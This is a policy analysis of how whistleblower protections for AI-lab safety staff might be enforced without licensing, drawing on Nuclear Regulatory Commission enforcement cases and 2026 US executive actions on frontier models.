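# Enforcing speak-up requirements on AI developers without a licensing regime

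## What is a speak-up requirement, and does anyone license AI developers?

A speak-up requirement is a legal duty on an employer to let staff raise safety concerns without punishment and to respond to them. Such duties make most sense in industries, such as American nuclear power, where an accident can hurt many people and employees are likely to see it coming first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, expects employers under its authority to keep workplaces where people raise problems freely, and it can back this expectation with penalties, public letters and binding orders.

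OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to find dangers in those models. These employees sometimes come into conflict with their employers. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons they dispute. A nuclear operator in such a dispute answers to the agency that licensed it. AI developers in the United States hold no comparable license, so it is an open question what else could enforce a speak-up requirement.

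### Three duties under one name

The most familiar part of a speak-up requirement is the ban on retaliation. Retaliation means punishing a worker for protected activity, which is an act, such as reporting a hazard, that the law forbids employers to punish. NRC rules call this "discrimination", which includes not only firing but any adverse action on pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment, according to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*. The agency also wants employees to feel free to raise a concern whether or not it has merit. This is sensible because if a rule protected only correct warnings, workers would risk their jobs by reporting a concern that might prove wrong.

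An employer could ignore every report without breaking a ban on retaliation. So a full requirement also includes a duty to provide working channels, where workers can raise a concern, someone has to look into it, and the worker gets an answer. At least one channel should probably lead outside the company, because some concerns are about management. Nuclear workers, for example, can go to their managers or straight to the NRC.

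Another duty is to maintain a climate in which people actually use the channels. The NRC calls this a safety-conscious work environment, and in a May 1996 policy statement the Commission told employers that it expected them to establish and maintain one. This duty is the hardest of the three to write into law because it depends on what several hundred people believe will happen to them if they speak up, which is harder to document than a dismissal. In March 2003 the NRC's commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to start writing a rule on the work environment and asked for guidance on best practices instead. So even in the nuclear industry, where a regulation bans retaliation, the climate duty is only an expectation.

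An invented case shows why the climate needs separate attention. Suppose Dana, an engineer at an AI developer, tells her manager that the team skipped a safety test before a release. The company fires her that month. She files a complaint, and two years later a judge finds that the company punished her for the report and awards her back pay and legal costs, which roughly compensate her. Her forty colleagues saw her fired within weeks of speaking up and heard nothing for two years. They then learned that she had recovered her salary, but that doing so had required her to be right, keep good records and live without that salary for two years. The next engineer who notices a skipped test keeps quiet. Because the company never has to punish him, he has no claim to bring, and no judge hears about the test.

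The NRC calls the fear that spread among Dana's colleagues a chilling effect. Her award did nothing to reduce that fear, and a larger award might not have done much more.

### What a license gives a regulator

A license is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A company must get the license before it starts, and the regulator can withhold it until satisfied. The regulator can also attach conditions, inspect the company for compliance, and suspend or withdraw the license if the company doesn't comply. A license condition is a duty written into the license, so breaking the duty breaches the license. It can cover matters that no statute addresses. For instance, a regulator could require a company to hire outsiders to survey its staff every year and hand over the results.

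When a company needs no license, an official who suspects it of retaliation has to find a statute it has broken, prove the breach and ask a court for a remedy. The company carries on as before while the case runs. Under a license, delay tends to hurt the company. If it is waiting for permission to restart a plant, it has a strong reason to settle quickly and to agree to things that a court might never have ordered.

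No American statute requires AI developers to get a license before training or releasing a model. State law does put some duties on the largest developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires them to publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow it.

### The voluntary framework and the June export controls

The federal position has been less clear since the summer of 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design, together with developers, a voluntary framework for government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier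 models". Developers that join the framework let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", the outside organizations that get a model early.

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A closing clause adds that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so an employee could not base a claim on it. Lawyers at Skadden conclude in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the order imposes no licensing or preclearance. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considers this a defect, arguing in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the president created the framework for a workable regime but failed to make it mandatory.

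Ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a company needs an export license for particular transactions. The letter covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, models Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the letter was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia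 or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

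So for 18 days an American AI developer did need a license, but it was a license to export two products, whereas the NRC issues licenses to operate. An export license covers only a transfer. It doesn't put inspectors in the exporter's building or give the Commerce Department an ongoing interest in how the exporter treats its engineers.

The legal footing was also new and may not hold. Lawyers at Mayer Brown point out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had supported the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no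 interagency review had taken place and that the law required none.

### Is this licensing?

Several observers think the voluntary framework and the export controls together amount to a licensing system, despite the order's disclaimer. Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, having argued the point at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. On this account, no single step creates a licensing regime, but together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the model is released to the public.

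Conner's second-best evidence, after the Anthropic letter, is OpenAI's later release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in July. Commentators with quite different politics had reached much the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June post at the Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as setting up an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained to Semafor of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

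The administration says the framework is voluntary, and on paper it is. Conner still seems to be right on the narrow question of who controls a release, because a developer that turns down a request now knows what letter it may receive. But most of what makes a license useful to a safety regulator is missing, at least in public. There are no published standards, no lasting conditions on how the company runs itself, and no inspections to check compliance. The government has shown that it can stop a product, which gives it considerable leverage that it can use to get promises on other subjects.

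According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for model releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement contains four, covering early access for government testers, fast sharing of information about safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and a common industry standard. None of the seven addresses how the company treats employees who raise concerns.

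### What the framework means for staff

The public record mentions staff only as a security problem. The order allows for "insider-risk" requirements when the government gets access to a model. The letter of June 12 shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's newest models for two weeks or more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources as saying that during the 30-day review "employees would be limited from accessing models", with detailed logs of who did. Axios did not specify whose employees. If the limit applies to the developer's own staff, a researcher with a doubt about a model could be unable to test it in the last month before release, when the doubt would be most useful.

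The White House has kept the framework secret. It said in August that it had finished the text on time but would not disclose it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it on September 1. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. One of them is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

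Nothing public ties the government's leverage over releases to the treatment of staff. Those seven pages could contain such a clause, but that seems unlikely, since the order is about hacking and early access, and the people who described the framework to reporters mentioned nothing of the kind. A secret clause would also be of little use, because employees can't rely on a protection they have never heard of. Export-control law would be an awkward way to protect staff too. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and it is hard to see how the dismissal of a safety researcher bears on that. A bargained commitment could go further than the statute does, but the government would first have to ask for it.

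### Five tasks for any substitute

Without a licensing regime, other bodies would have to enforce speak-up requirements with whatever powers they have. Enforcement consists of five tasks.

Someone has to detect the problem. Complaints will reveal some retaliation, but they are a poor way to find out whether employees are staying silent. After Dana's dismissal, for example, her colleagues had nothing to complain about. Finding out whether people are afraid requires asking them, preferably before the company has punished anyone.

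Someone has to investigate, because employers rarely admit that they fired a person for raising a safety concern. They say the person performed poorly or leaked information, and sometimes that is the true reason. The employer holds nearly all the evidence, so an investigator needs the power to demand internal messages and question managers to determine the real reason.

Someone has to punish the employer with a penalty large enough to deter retaliation. Two years of one engineer's salary will not deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Compensating the worker for what they lost, through reinstatement, back pay and legal costs, is a separate task that a different body may perform. In the nuclear system, the Labor Department provides the personal remedies, while the NRC can act only against the employer.

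The last task, which takes the longest, is to restore a climate in which employees feel safe speaking up. Dana's colleagues would need to see the company change something, perhaps how it handles reports or who manages the team, and then see the next person who speaks up keep her job. An enforcer who closes the case once the fine and back pay are paid will not be there to check whether this happens.

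## How does the NRC enforce speak-up expectations at nuclear sites?

The NRC's 1996 policy statement on a safety-conscious work environment only sets an expectation, so an employer that falls short of it breaks no law. But the ban on retaliation is a binding rule, section 50.7 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.7), and the NRC can fine an employer that violates it.

The NRC can't penalize a company just because its engineers are afraid to speak. It has to prove that the company punished a particular worker for raising concerns. It can then use that case to get changes for the rest of the staff. Without such a case, the NRC can still send the company a public letter, and if the company is willing to negotiate, the NRC can turn its promises into a binding order.

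### What the rule forbids

10 CFR 50.7 covers companies that hold or seek a reactor license, and their contractors and subcontractors. In an amendment, the NRC (2007) clarified that it can fine contractors directly. Protected activity includes telling the employer or the NRC about a possible violation, testifying in a proceeding, and refusing to do something unlawful. The list is open-ended, but the worker's concern must bear on safety "definitively and specifically". The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021) uses that phrase, which comes from the courts. The board is a panel of NRC administrative judges that hears employers' challenges to enforcement.

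NRC staff must first show that the protected activity was more likely than not at least part of the reason for the punishment. The employer can then avoid a finding of retaliation by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The NRC's *Employee protection* also limits what employers can write into contracts. Under paragraph (f), no agreement about pay or conditions of employment may discourage a worker from giving the NRC information. This applies even to settlements of retaliation complaints, so an employer that pays a worker to drop a claim can't also pay her to keep information from the NRC.

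### From an allegation to a finding

A worker who thinks an employer has retaliated can go to the NRC, the Labor Department or both. The NRC (2025) sets out its steps in its Enforcement Policy, which it reissued in August 2025. The document is a policy statement, and the Commission can depart from it in a particular case.

Before any investigation starts, the worker and the employer can try mediation. If they settle, NRC staff check that the agreement doesn't restrict protected activity. If it passes, the NRC neither investigates the complaint nor takes enforcement action. This could suit a worker like Dana, who would recover her money without waiting two years for a judge. It would do less for her forty colleagues, because the NRC would make no finding about what the company did.

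If mediation fails or nobody tries it, the NRC's Office of Investigations can investigate by interviewing witnesses and collecting documents. When investigators substantiate an allegation, the agency usually offers the employer a predecisional enforcement conference, where the employer gives its account of the facts, the causes and what it has done to put things right. This is normally the last step before the NRC decides. The employer may also be able to mediate with the NRC itself, which usually leads to a confirmatory order.

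The agency can also decide to be lenient. It may drop a fine, or even the formal notice of violation, if the employer discovered the retaliation without government prompting and then repaired both the worker's situation and, where necessary, the wider climate. It may do the same if the employer settles promptly. But it normally refuses leniency if:

- the worker suffered for going directly to the NRC
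- the responsible manager ranked above a first-line supervisor
- past findings or settlements suggest a pattern
- the retaliation was particularly blatant.

These exceptions seem well chosen, since they describe the cases most likely to frighten other employees.

### How the NRC sets a penalty

NRC staff give each violation a severity level, from IV (least serious) to I (most serious), and consider a fine only for levels I to III. In the retaliation cases below, the level depended largely on how senior the responsible manager was. The base penalty varies with the kind of employer. A Level I violation carries the full base amount, a Level II violation 80 percent of it and a Level III violation 50 percent.

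| Type of employer | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | $360,000 | $288,000 | $180,000 |
| Maker of fuel from the most sensitive nuclear material | $180,000 | $144,000 | $90,000 |
| Other fuel maker or spent-fuel store | $90,000 | $72,000 | $45,000 |
| Contractor, test reactor or waste disposal site | $36,000 | $28,800 | $18,000 |
| Research reactor, university or doctor's office | $18,000 | $14,400 | $9,000 |

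These amounts come from the August 2025 edition of the policy and may be slightly out of date. According to a note under the NRC's table, the reactor figure is the statutory maximum rounded down to the nearest $10,000. That maximum has been $372,240 per violation per day since January 2025, which would make the reactor figure $370,000. The maximum did not rise in 2026, because a government shutdown left the agency without the inflation data it needed, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

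The staff then adjust the base penalty by asking whether the employer deserves credit for identifying the problem and whether its corrective action was prompt and comprehensive. An employer that earns both credits normally pays nothing, one that earns a single credit pays the base penalty, and one that earns neither pays double. If a Level III violation was not willful and the employer has had no serious enforcement action in roughly the past two years, the staff consider only the corrective action.

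The NRC applies a stricter test of corrective action in retaliation cases. It normally counts the action as comprehensive only if the employer both provides a remedy for the worker and addresses the broader environment for raising concerns. For example, a reactor operator that commits a Level II violation and identifies it without help would owe nothing if it reinstated the worker and repaired that environment, but $288,000 if it only reinstated the worker. The 1996 expectation about the environment is still not a rule, but ignoring it can increase the fine for a company that has broken the rule against retaliation.

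Finally, the staff can raise or lower the result to fit the case, though not above the statutory maximum for a single violation. They can also fine an employer for each day of a continuing violation if the employer knew about the problem and had a clear chance to fix it. The NRC doesn't intend its fines to put companies out of business or make it harder for them to operate safely, and it issues an order when it wants to stop an activity.

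### The $606,942 penalty against TVA

The largest retaliation penalty of recent years shows how the NRC calculates penalties and how little of one can remain after the employer contests it.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility with three nuclear plants, already had a long record with the NRC. In the 1990s the NRC proposed a fine because the Labor Department had found that TVA refused to hire a former employee with a history of raising safety concerns. The NRC held back the fine while TVA appealed, and a federal court reversed the finding in January 1998. In 2009 TVA accepted a confirmatory order after retaliation complaints at its Browns Ferry plant. The NRC sent TVA a chilling-effect letter about control-room operators at its Watts Bar plant in March 2016 and issued another confirmatory order in July 2017.

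The events behind the 2020 penalty began in March 2018. Erin Henderson, TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing, complained internally that several employees were harassing and undermining her. They included Michael McBrearty, who worked at the Sequoyah plant, and Beth Wetzel, who reported to Henderson. Both had raised concerns of their own, including about a chilled work environment. TVA's lawyers investigated and largely sided with Henderson. TVA put McBrearty on paid leave for 83 days, until he resigned to take another job. It put Wetzel on paid leave in October 2018 and dismissed her in January 2019. Joseph Shea, the vice president who made that decision, acted on the lawyers' recommendation. An internal board whose job was to catch retaliation had also approved it.

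McBrearty had settled a separate complaint with the Labor Department by July 2019, according to a letter from OSHA (2019), the department's workplace-safety agency. The NRC nevertheless continued its two inquiries, finishing them in October 2019 and January 2020. In August 2020, NRC staff cited TVA for four violations, two for each worker.

The staff treated McBrearty's pair as a Level II problem and Wetzel's as Level I, because of Shea's rank and what happened to Wetzel. *NRC Cites TVA, Two Senior Leaders for Discrimination Violations*, in the law firm newsletter Nuclear Employer Alert, reports that the staff doubled the base amount in each case because there were two adverse actions. For Wetzel, doubling gave $600,000, which was more than the law allowed for one violation. The NRC's *Order Imposing Civil Penalty* (2020) gives the total as 2 × $303,471, which suggests that the staff cut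 each doubled penalty to the legal maximum at the time. The McBrearty column below is based on the 80 percent rule for Level II.

| | McBrearty | Wetzel |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged adverse actions | Complaint and investigation; paid leave | Complaint and investigation; paid leave and dismissal |
| Severity level | II | I |
| Base penalty | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| Doubled | $480,000 | $600,000 |
| After the statutory maximum | $303,471 | $303,471 |

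The fine totaled $606,942. Because of the maximum, the difference in severity did not affect the amount, which stayed the same even after the staff lowered the severity of three of the four violations.

This was a very large sum by the NRC's standards. Proposed penalties for all violations at all NRC-licensed facilities had averaged just over $200,000 a year from 2014 to 2018, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Utility Dive. Lyman also pointed out that employees had filed more than twenty allegations at Watts Bar in 2019 and nearly as many at Browns Ferry, many of them about retaliation or a chilled environment. He took this as a sign of continuing problems, and he is probably right, although those employees were at least willing to talk to the NRC.

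### Why the TVA case collapsed

TVA denied all four violations and asked for a hearing. It never had to pay.

The case against the managers failed first. The NRC had barred Shea from licensed nuclear work for five years, effective immediately. A licensing board set aside the immediate effect because the staff had no evidence that TVA's lawyers and review board were providing cover for deliberate retaliation. The Commission that heads the NRC unanimously agreed in January 2021. A week later the staff withdrew the ban and a notice of violation they had issued to Henderson.

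In November 2021 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board dismissed three of the violations against TVA and part of the fourth. NRC staff had argued that an action is retaliatory if it would deter a reasonable worker from raising concerns. An old section of the agency's enforcement manual, *Discrimination for Engaging in Protected Activities*, had told them to read "discrimination" broadly, to include intimidation and harassment. The board instead relied on the wording of the statute, and held that it covers only actions that change a worker's compensation, terms, conditions or privileges of employment. Henderson's filing of her complaint, the investigation and leave on full pay changed none of these.

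The staff's test would suit a regulator worried about chilling effects, because seeing a colleague sent home for 83 days, even with pay, can discourage other workers from speaking up. But the board pointed out that Congress had protected workers from threats and harassment in other laws, such as the False Claims Act, and had used narrower language for nuclear workers.

The board's reading also has a practical argument in its favor. Henderson said that she was a victim of retaliation herself, and an employer can't tell whether a complaint is honest until it has investigated. Nuclear Employer Alert had made the same argument against the penalty when the NRC announced it. The staff replied that TVA's inquiries were never serious and "sought from the outset to validate pre-formed conclusions". That is a real danger, because an employer can easily use an internal investigation to collect reasons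 for firing someone. But the board's reading still allows the NRC to act if the investigation ends in dismissal, and it left room for a case in which an employer keeps someone on leave unreasonably or lets an investigation drag on.

Wetzel's dismissal was such a case, and the board let that part of the fourth violation go to a hearing, though it had so far seen only "scant evidence" of retaliation. The hearing never took place. Five days after the ruling, the NRC staff withdrew everything, including the penalty, in *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021).

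In *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (Pillsbury, 2021), TVA's lawyers treat the ruling as a precedent. One licensing board's decision doesn't bind the next, but the next board will apply the same statute. For now, an employer that responds to a troublesome engineer with an investigation and a few months of paid leave has probably not violated 10 CFR 50.7.

### Florida Power and Light and its contractor

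The NRC had a stronger case against Florida Power and Light (FPL), partly because a manager tampered with the evidence. In March 2017 the contractor Framatome was refueling a reactor at FPL's St. Lucie plant. Framatome's lead supervisor filed a report about a requirement that workers wear several radiation dosimeters. The next day an FPL vice president, Tom Summers, emailed and called a Framatome vice president. Framatome then cancelled the supervisor's next assignment, at another FPL plant.

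Both companies denied retaliating. They argued that the supervisor had suffered no adverse action because he had lost no working time. The NRC disagreed, noting that he was a good performer and that Summers' explanation conflicted with other witnesses' accounts. Meindertsma reports in *St. Lucie Retaliation Violation* that the agency cited FPL for a Level II violation and proposed the base penalty of $232,000. This is 80 percent of $290,000, so it fits the formula without any adjustment.

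The staff concluded that a reasonable person would see the cancelled transfer as materially adverse and that it could deter others from raising concerns. This is close to the test the licensing board rejected in TVA's case. The staff's conclusion might still hold, since courts have treated unwanted transfers as punishment, and losing an assignment is a more concrete loss than being the subject of a complaint.

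Framatome received its own notice of violation, at Level III and without a fine. The NRC gave three reasons: FPL had started the retaliation and had influence over Framatome's managers, FPL had already received a penalty for it, and Framatome had quickly found the supervisor another post, though not an equal one. A fine would have been small anyway. The base penalty for a contractor's Level III violation is $18,000 at today's rates. In practice, the NRC influences contractors largely through the license holder, which can lose money for what its contractors do and so has a strong reason to supervise them.

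The consequences were worse for Summers than for either company. After the NRC told him it suspected retaliation, he gave FPL a work journal that seemed to support his account and said he had found it at the plant. Badge records showed he had not been there. FPL hired forensic analysts, who found that the supposedly two-year-old entries were less than a year old. The NRC barred him from licensed work for five years.

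Bans of this kind are the NRC's main sanction against individuals, whom it rarely fines. They normally last up to five years, but the agency can impose a permanent ban in serious cases. In retaliation cases the manager's rank matters a lot, because under the policy staff are supposed to disregard how important the underlying technical issue was. The NRC normally publishes these actions on its website. A ban may well deter a manager more than a fine that the company pays. It is also harder for the agency to defend, because when the person has no personal NRC license, the staff normally need to show deliberate misconduct, which they couldn't do in Shea's case.

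### Chilling-effect letters

A fine penalizes an employer for one past act of retaliation. To address the act's effect on other staff, the NRC can send a chilling-effect letter. In this public letter, it tells the employer that staff may be afraid to raise concerns and asks what the employer will do about it.

The NRC often sends a letter after a finding, by the agency or another body, that someone suffered retaliation. At the Artificial Island nuclear complex in New Jersey, which the utility PSEG operates, a PSEG contractor fired security manager Robert Scull after he raised concerns about staffing practices that may have broken NRC rules. A federal jury awarded him $400,000 in compensatory damages. The NRC held PSEG responsible for the contractor's conduct and wrote to the company, giving it 30 days to report how it would prevent a chilling effect, according to Utility Dive. The NRC can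 also send a letter because of what it learns about a workplace, without a verdict in any individual case. Its 2016 letter about Watts Bar came from concerns among the plant's operators.

PSEG responded that its employees do raise concerns and that it would "again reinforce" its expectation that they do so. An employer can easily write such a response, and it is hard to check. The NRC's letter carries no fine or order, so an employer that wants to do the minimum can probably satisfy it with training sessions and a memo from the chief executive.

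Even so, the NRC can send the letter without proving, as it must for a penalty, that the employer broke 10 CFR 50.7, so the narrow definition of punishment that defeated the TVA penalty isn't an obstacle. The letter also arrives before a contested case would end, and employees can read it because it is public. Dana's colleagues would at least have learned from a letter like this that someone outside the company had noticed her dismissal and demanded an answer by a certain date.

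The employer also knows that the NRC can issue a formal demand for information to help it decide whether to impose an order. If the employer breaks a promise to the agency, the NRC can issue a notice of deviation, which asks for a written explanation, and can then consider making the promise binding.

### Confirmatory orders

Most binding promises that employers make about the work environment come from mediation with the NRC. The talks are confidential, but if the two sides reach an agreement, the agency normally writes the terms into a confirmatory order and publishes it in the Federal Register. The company is then legally required to keep its promises.

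The NRC's 2019 order to Southern Nuclear shows what the agency and a company exchange. Southern Nuclear was building two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia. The NRC had concluded that a former manager, Thomas Saunders, retaliated against a contract worker. In a separate case, Mark Rauckhorst, the executive vice president in charge of construction, had told the contractor Westinghouse to remove 14 people from the site. One of them, who had raised concerns about design and code compliance a few years earlier, lost his job, and the NRC concluded that those concerns were part of the reason.

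Southern Nuclear agreed to keep a process for checking, before taking serious disciplinary action such as a dismissal, whether protected activity had played a part. It also agreed to improve the safety culture and the climate for raising concerns. The order credited it with having set up a single program to receive and investigate concerns from across the construction site, including ones unrelated to nuclear safety. In return for the company's commitments, the NRC dropped any notice of violation or other enforcement action against it over the two cases. The two sides "agree to disagree" on whether anyone had retaliated, according to *NRC Cites Additional Vogtle Retaliation Violations* (Meindertsma, 2019).

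The NRC gave up a finding against the company and any chance of a fine. Southern Nuclear gave up the chance to clear its name at a hearing. It also accepted duties that the NRC could not have imposed simply by citing 10 CFR 50.7, which does not require companies to review dismissals in advance. Neither worker got a finding that the company had wronged him. The NRC handled the managers' cases separately. Saunders agreed to an order that barred him from the industry for several years, while Rauckhorst received a Level III notice without a ban.

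TVA's victory two years later makes it look as though Southern Nuclear gave up a lot in this bargain, but most employers can't know in advance that they will win. Meindertsma, who writes for nuclear employers, considers it plainly less burdensome to offer better programs than to litigate. He also warns employers that each such settlement can push other companies to "ratchet up" their own programs. This helps the NRC, which has no general rule on the work environment, because other companies can learn from an order against one of them what the agency now expects.

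The order is probably the best tool described so far for restoring a climate where workers speak up. A fine goes to the government and closes the matter, while an order can require changes in how a company handles dismissals that the NRC can inspect afterwards. But the company needs a reason to agree to an order. Without a credible threat of a penalty or a ban, Southern Nuclear would have had little to gain by signing.

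### How a license condition differs from an order

Orders and license conditions bind an employer equally, and the NRC can punish a breach of either. They differ in how the duty arises and whom it can cover.

The NRC can write a condition into a license when it grants or amends the license, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The condition binds the license holder until the license changes again. An order is a separate directive, which the agency usually issues because of a particular event. It can go to people with no license, including contractors and individual managers, as it did with Shea and Summers. The recipient can normally ask for a hearing before an order takes effect. The NRC can make an order effective immediately if safety requires it or if the conduct was willful, but a board may later disagree with that decision, as one did in Shea's case.

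The two tools overlap because an order can modify a license, so the agency can add a lasting duty to a license it granted decades ago. It can also use an order to bring in outsiders, as it did in 1996 at the Millstone plant in Connecticut.

For speak-up duties, the choice between an order and a license condition depends mostly on timing. If a company has promised to retrain its supervisors by June, it needs an order that sets that deadline. A duty meant to last as long as the plant runs, such as a yearly staff survey, fits more naturally in a license condition, which can be justified without waiting for a retaliation case.

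### What has changed since May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which is meant to get more reactors built. It requires the NRC to review its regulations and guidance and revise them wholesale (NRC, 2026). So far it seems to have had little effect on the rules about retaliation.

The Commission approved a revised Enforcement Policy in November 2025, and the NRC (2026) put it into effect on February 27, 2026. Most of it concerns matters such as lost radioactive sources and spent-fuel storage. The agency had asked for comments on the changes in December 2020, so they can't have originated with the executive order. Three of them do bear on retaliation cases, according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), a law firm's summary. The revision:

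- clarifies how employers earn credit for identifying and correcting a violation
- states openly that the NRC will usually want broader corrective action from mediation than it would get from ordinary enforcement
- clarifies when the agency will punish a person who made an allegation and also engaged in deliberate misconduct.

The last of these is reasonable because a worker shouldn't be able to escape responsibility for sabotage by filing a complaint first. But workers who broke a rule while gathering evidence may hesitate to come forward if they think the agency will act against them, and a clear standard only helps if workers know about it.

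NRC staff updated their enforcement manual in July 2026 to match the new policy. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), the manual now clarifies when the agency will consider a fine in a retaliation case and adds guidance on people who make allegations and are themselves guilty of misconduct. Fines therefore remain formally available.

When the Commission approved the policy, it told its staff to seek its approval for any further changes that the executive order requires, according to an NRC memorandum. In 2026 the agency also overhauled its Reactor Oversight Program and the Differing Views Program, which lets its employees record disagreement with its decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026).

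The larger change is in how often reactor operators are fined. In 2025, the NRC proposed $203,400 in penalties for all violations across the industry, compared with a five-year average of $311,400. That total was less than the base penalty for one Level II act of retaliation at a reactor. None of the penalties were for reactor licensees, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Investigations of alleged retaliation rose in the 2025 fiscal year but remained well below their pre-pandemic level (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

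## Which NRC powers depend on the license, and how well have they worked?

The NRC's enforcement powers come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and most of them can be used against an employer that holds no license. The NRC can fine an unlicensed supplier, question its managers under oath and give it orders. Suspension and revocation apply only to licenses, and the power to inspect depends almost entirely on licensing because Congress tied it to licensed activities. A license also lets the NRC demand a sworn account of a workplace where employees are afraid to speak up, before it has proved that anyone broke a rule.

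### Where each power comes from

The table uses the Act's section numbers, which the NRC cites in its letters. The same provisions have different numbers in Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

| Power | Section of the Act | Whom it reaches | Must the target hold a license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 234 | Any person who breaks a licensing provision, or a rule or order under one | No |
| Sworn answers | 161c | Any person, by subpoena if necessary | No |
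| Sworn answers | 182 | Applicants and license holders | Yes, or be applying for one |
| Inspection | 161o | Activities under a license, and some nuclear research | Usually, though suppliers can come within it |
| Binding order | 161b and 161i | Anyone whose conduct bears on nuclear material or an authorized activity | No |
| Suspension or revocation | 186 | License holders | Yes |

The NRC can fine a company for breaking 10 CFR 50.7, the ban on retaliation. Section 234 of the Act allows fines for any violation "for which a license may be revoked", and section 186 makes breaking any NRC regulation a ground for revocation. The NRC says it can also fine suppliers that have no license, because section 234 applies to "any person", which the Act defines to include practically every individual, company and public body.

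The NRC can get sworn answers in two ways. Section 161c lets it put anyone under oath and subpoena testimony or documents. If the recipient refuses, section 233 of the Act lets the Attorney General ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt (U.S. Code). Section 182 is narrower but quicker. It lets the NRC require written statements from a license holder to decide whether to change or revoke the license. The agency's rules for newer reactor licenses impose a similar duty, which lasts until the license ends (eCFR, *Title 10*).

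Under the NRC's procedural rules, a license holder that receives a formal demand for information must answer it under oath, while anyone else may decline and explain why the NRC should not have asked (eCFR).

Orders, by contrast, bind anyone under the NRC's authority, licensed or not. Any member of the public can petition for an order, and the Attorney General can seek an injunction if the recipient disobeys it.

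Revocation is the most drastic power and probably the least usable. After revoking a plant's license, the NRC can take back its nuclear material and, in extreme cases, enter and run the plant itself. Section 188 allows it to keep a plant operating without a license if the public needs the output (U.S. Code). A regulator is unlikely to go that far just because a manager fired one engineer. The power still strengthens milder measures, since a company that ignores a letter knows the agency could escalate to revocation.

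### The letter to the University of Missouri

In March 2001 the NRC used several of these sections together in a letter to the University of Missouri, which runs a research reactor at its Columbia campus. Investigators had not substantiated a claim that managers punished a senior research scientist for raising safety concerns. They had substantiated an anonymous allegation that staff were reluctant to raise concerns for fear of retaliation, but identified no violation of NRC requirements.

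The agency still had reason to worry, because in 1994 it had issued a citation over retaliation against two employees at the same reactor. The university had then taken steps to reassure its staff. NRC (2001) gave the university 60 days to state, in writing and under oath, how free employees were to report problems without fear and whether the measures that followed the 1994 case were still working. If they weren't, the university had to include plans to fix them. The NRC suggested that someone whose normal job did not involve the reactor could do the review, and it asked the university to present the results at a public meeting.

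The letter cited four sections of the Act, and each contributed something different:

- Section 161c gave the NRC authority to gather information and take it under oath.
- Section 161o let it require reports about the licensed activity, here the running of the reactor.
- Section 182 obliged the university, as a license holder, to supply a written statement that would help the agency decide what to do about the license.
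- Section 186 supplied the threat, because the NRC can revoke a license over what such a statement reveals.

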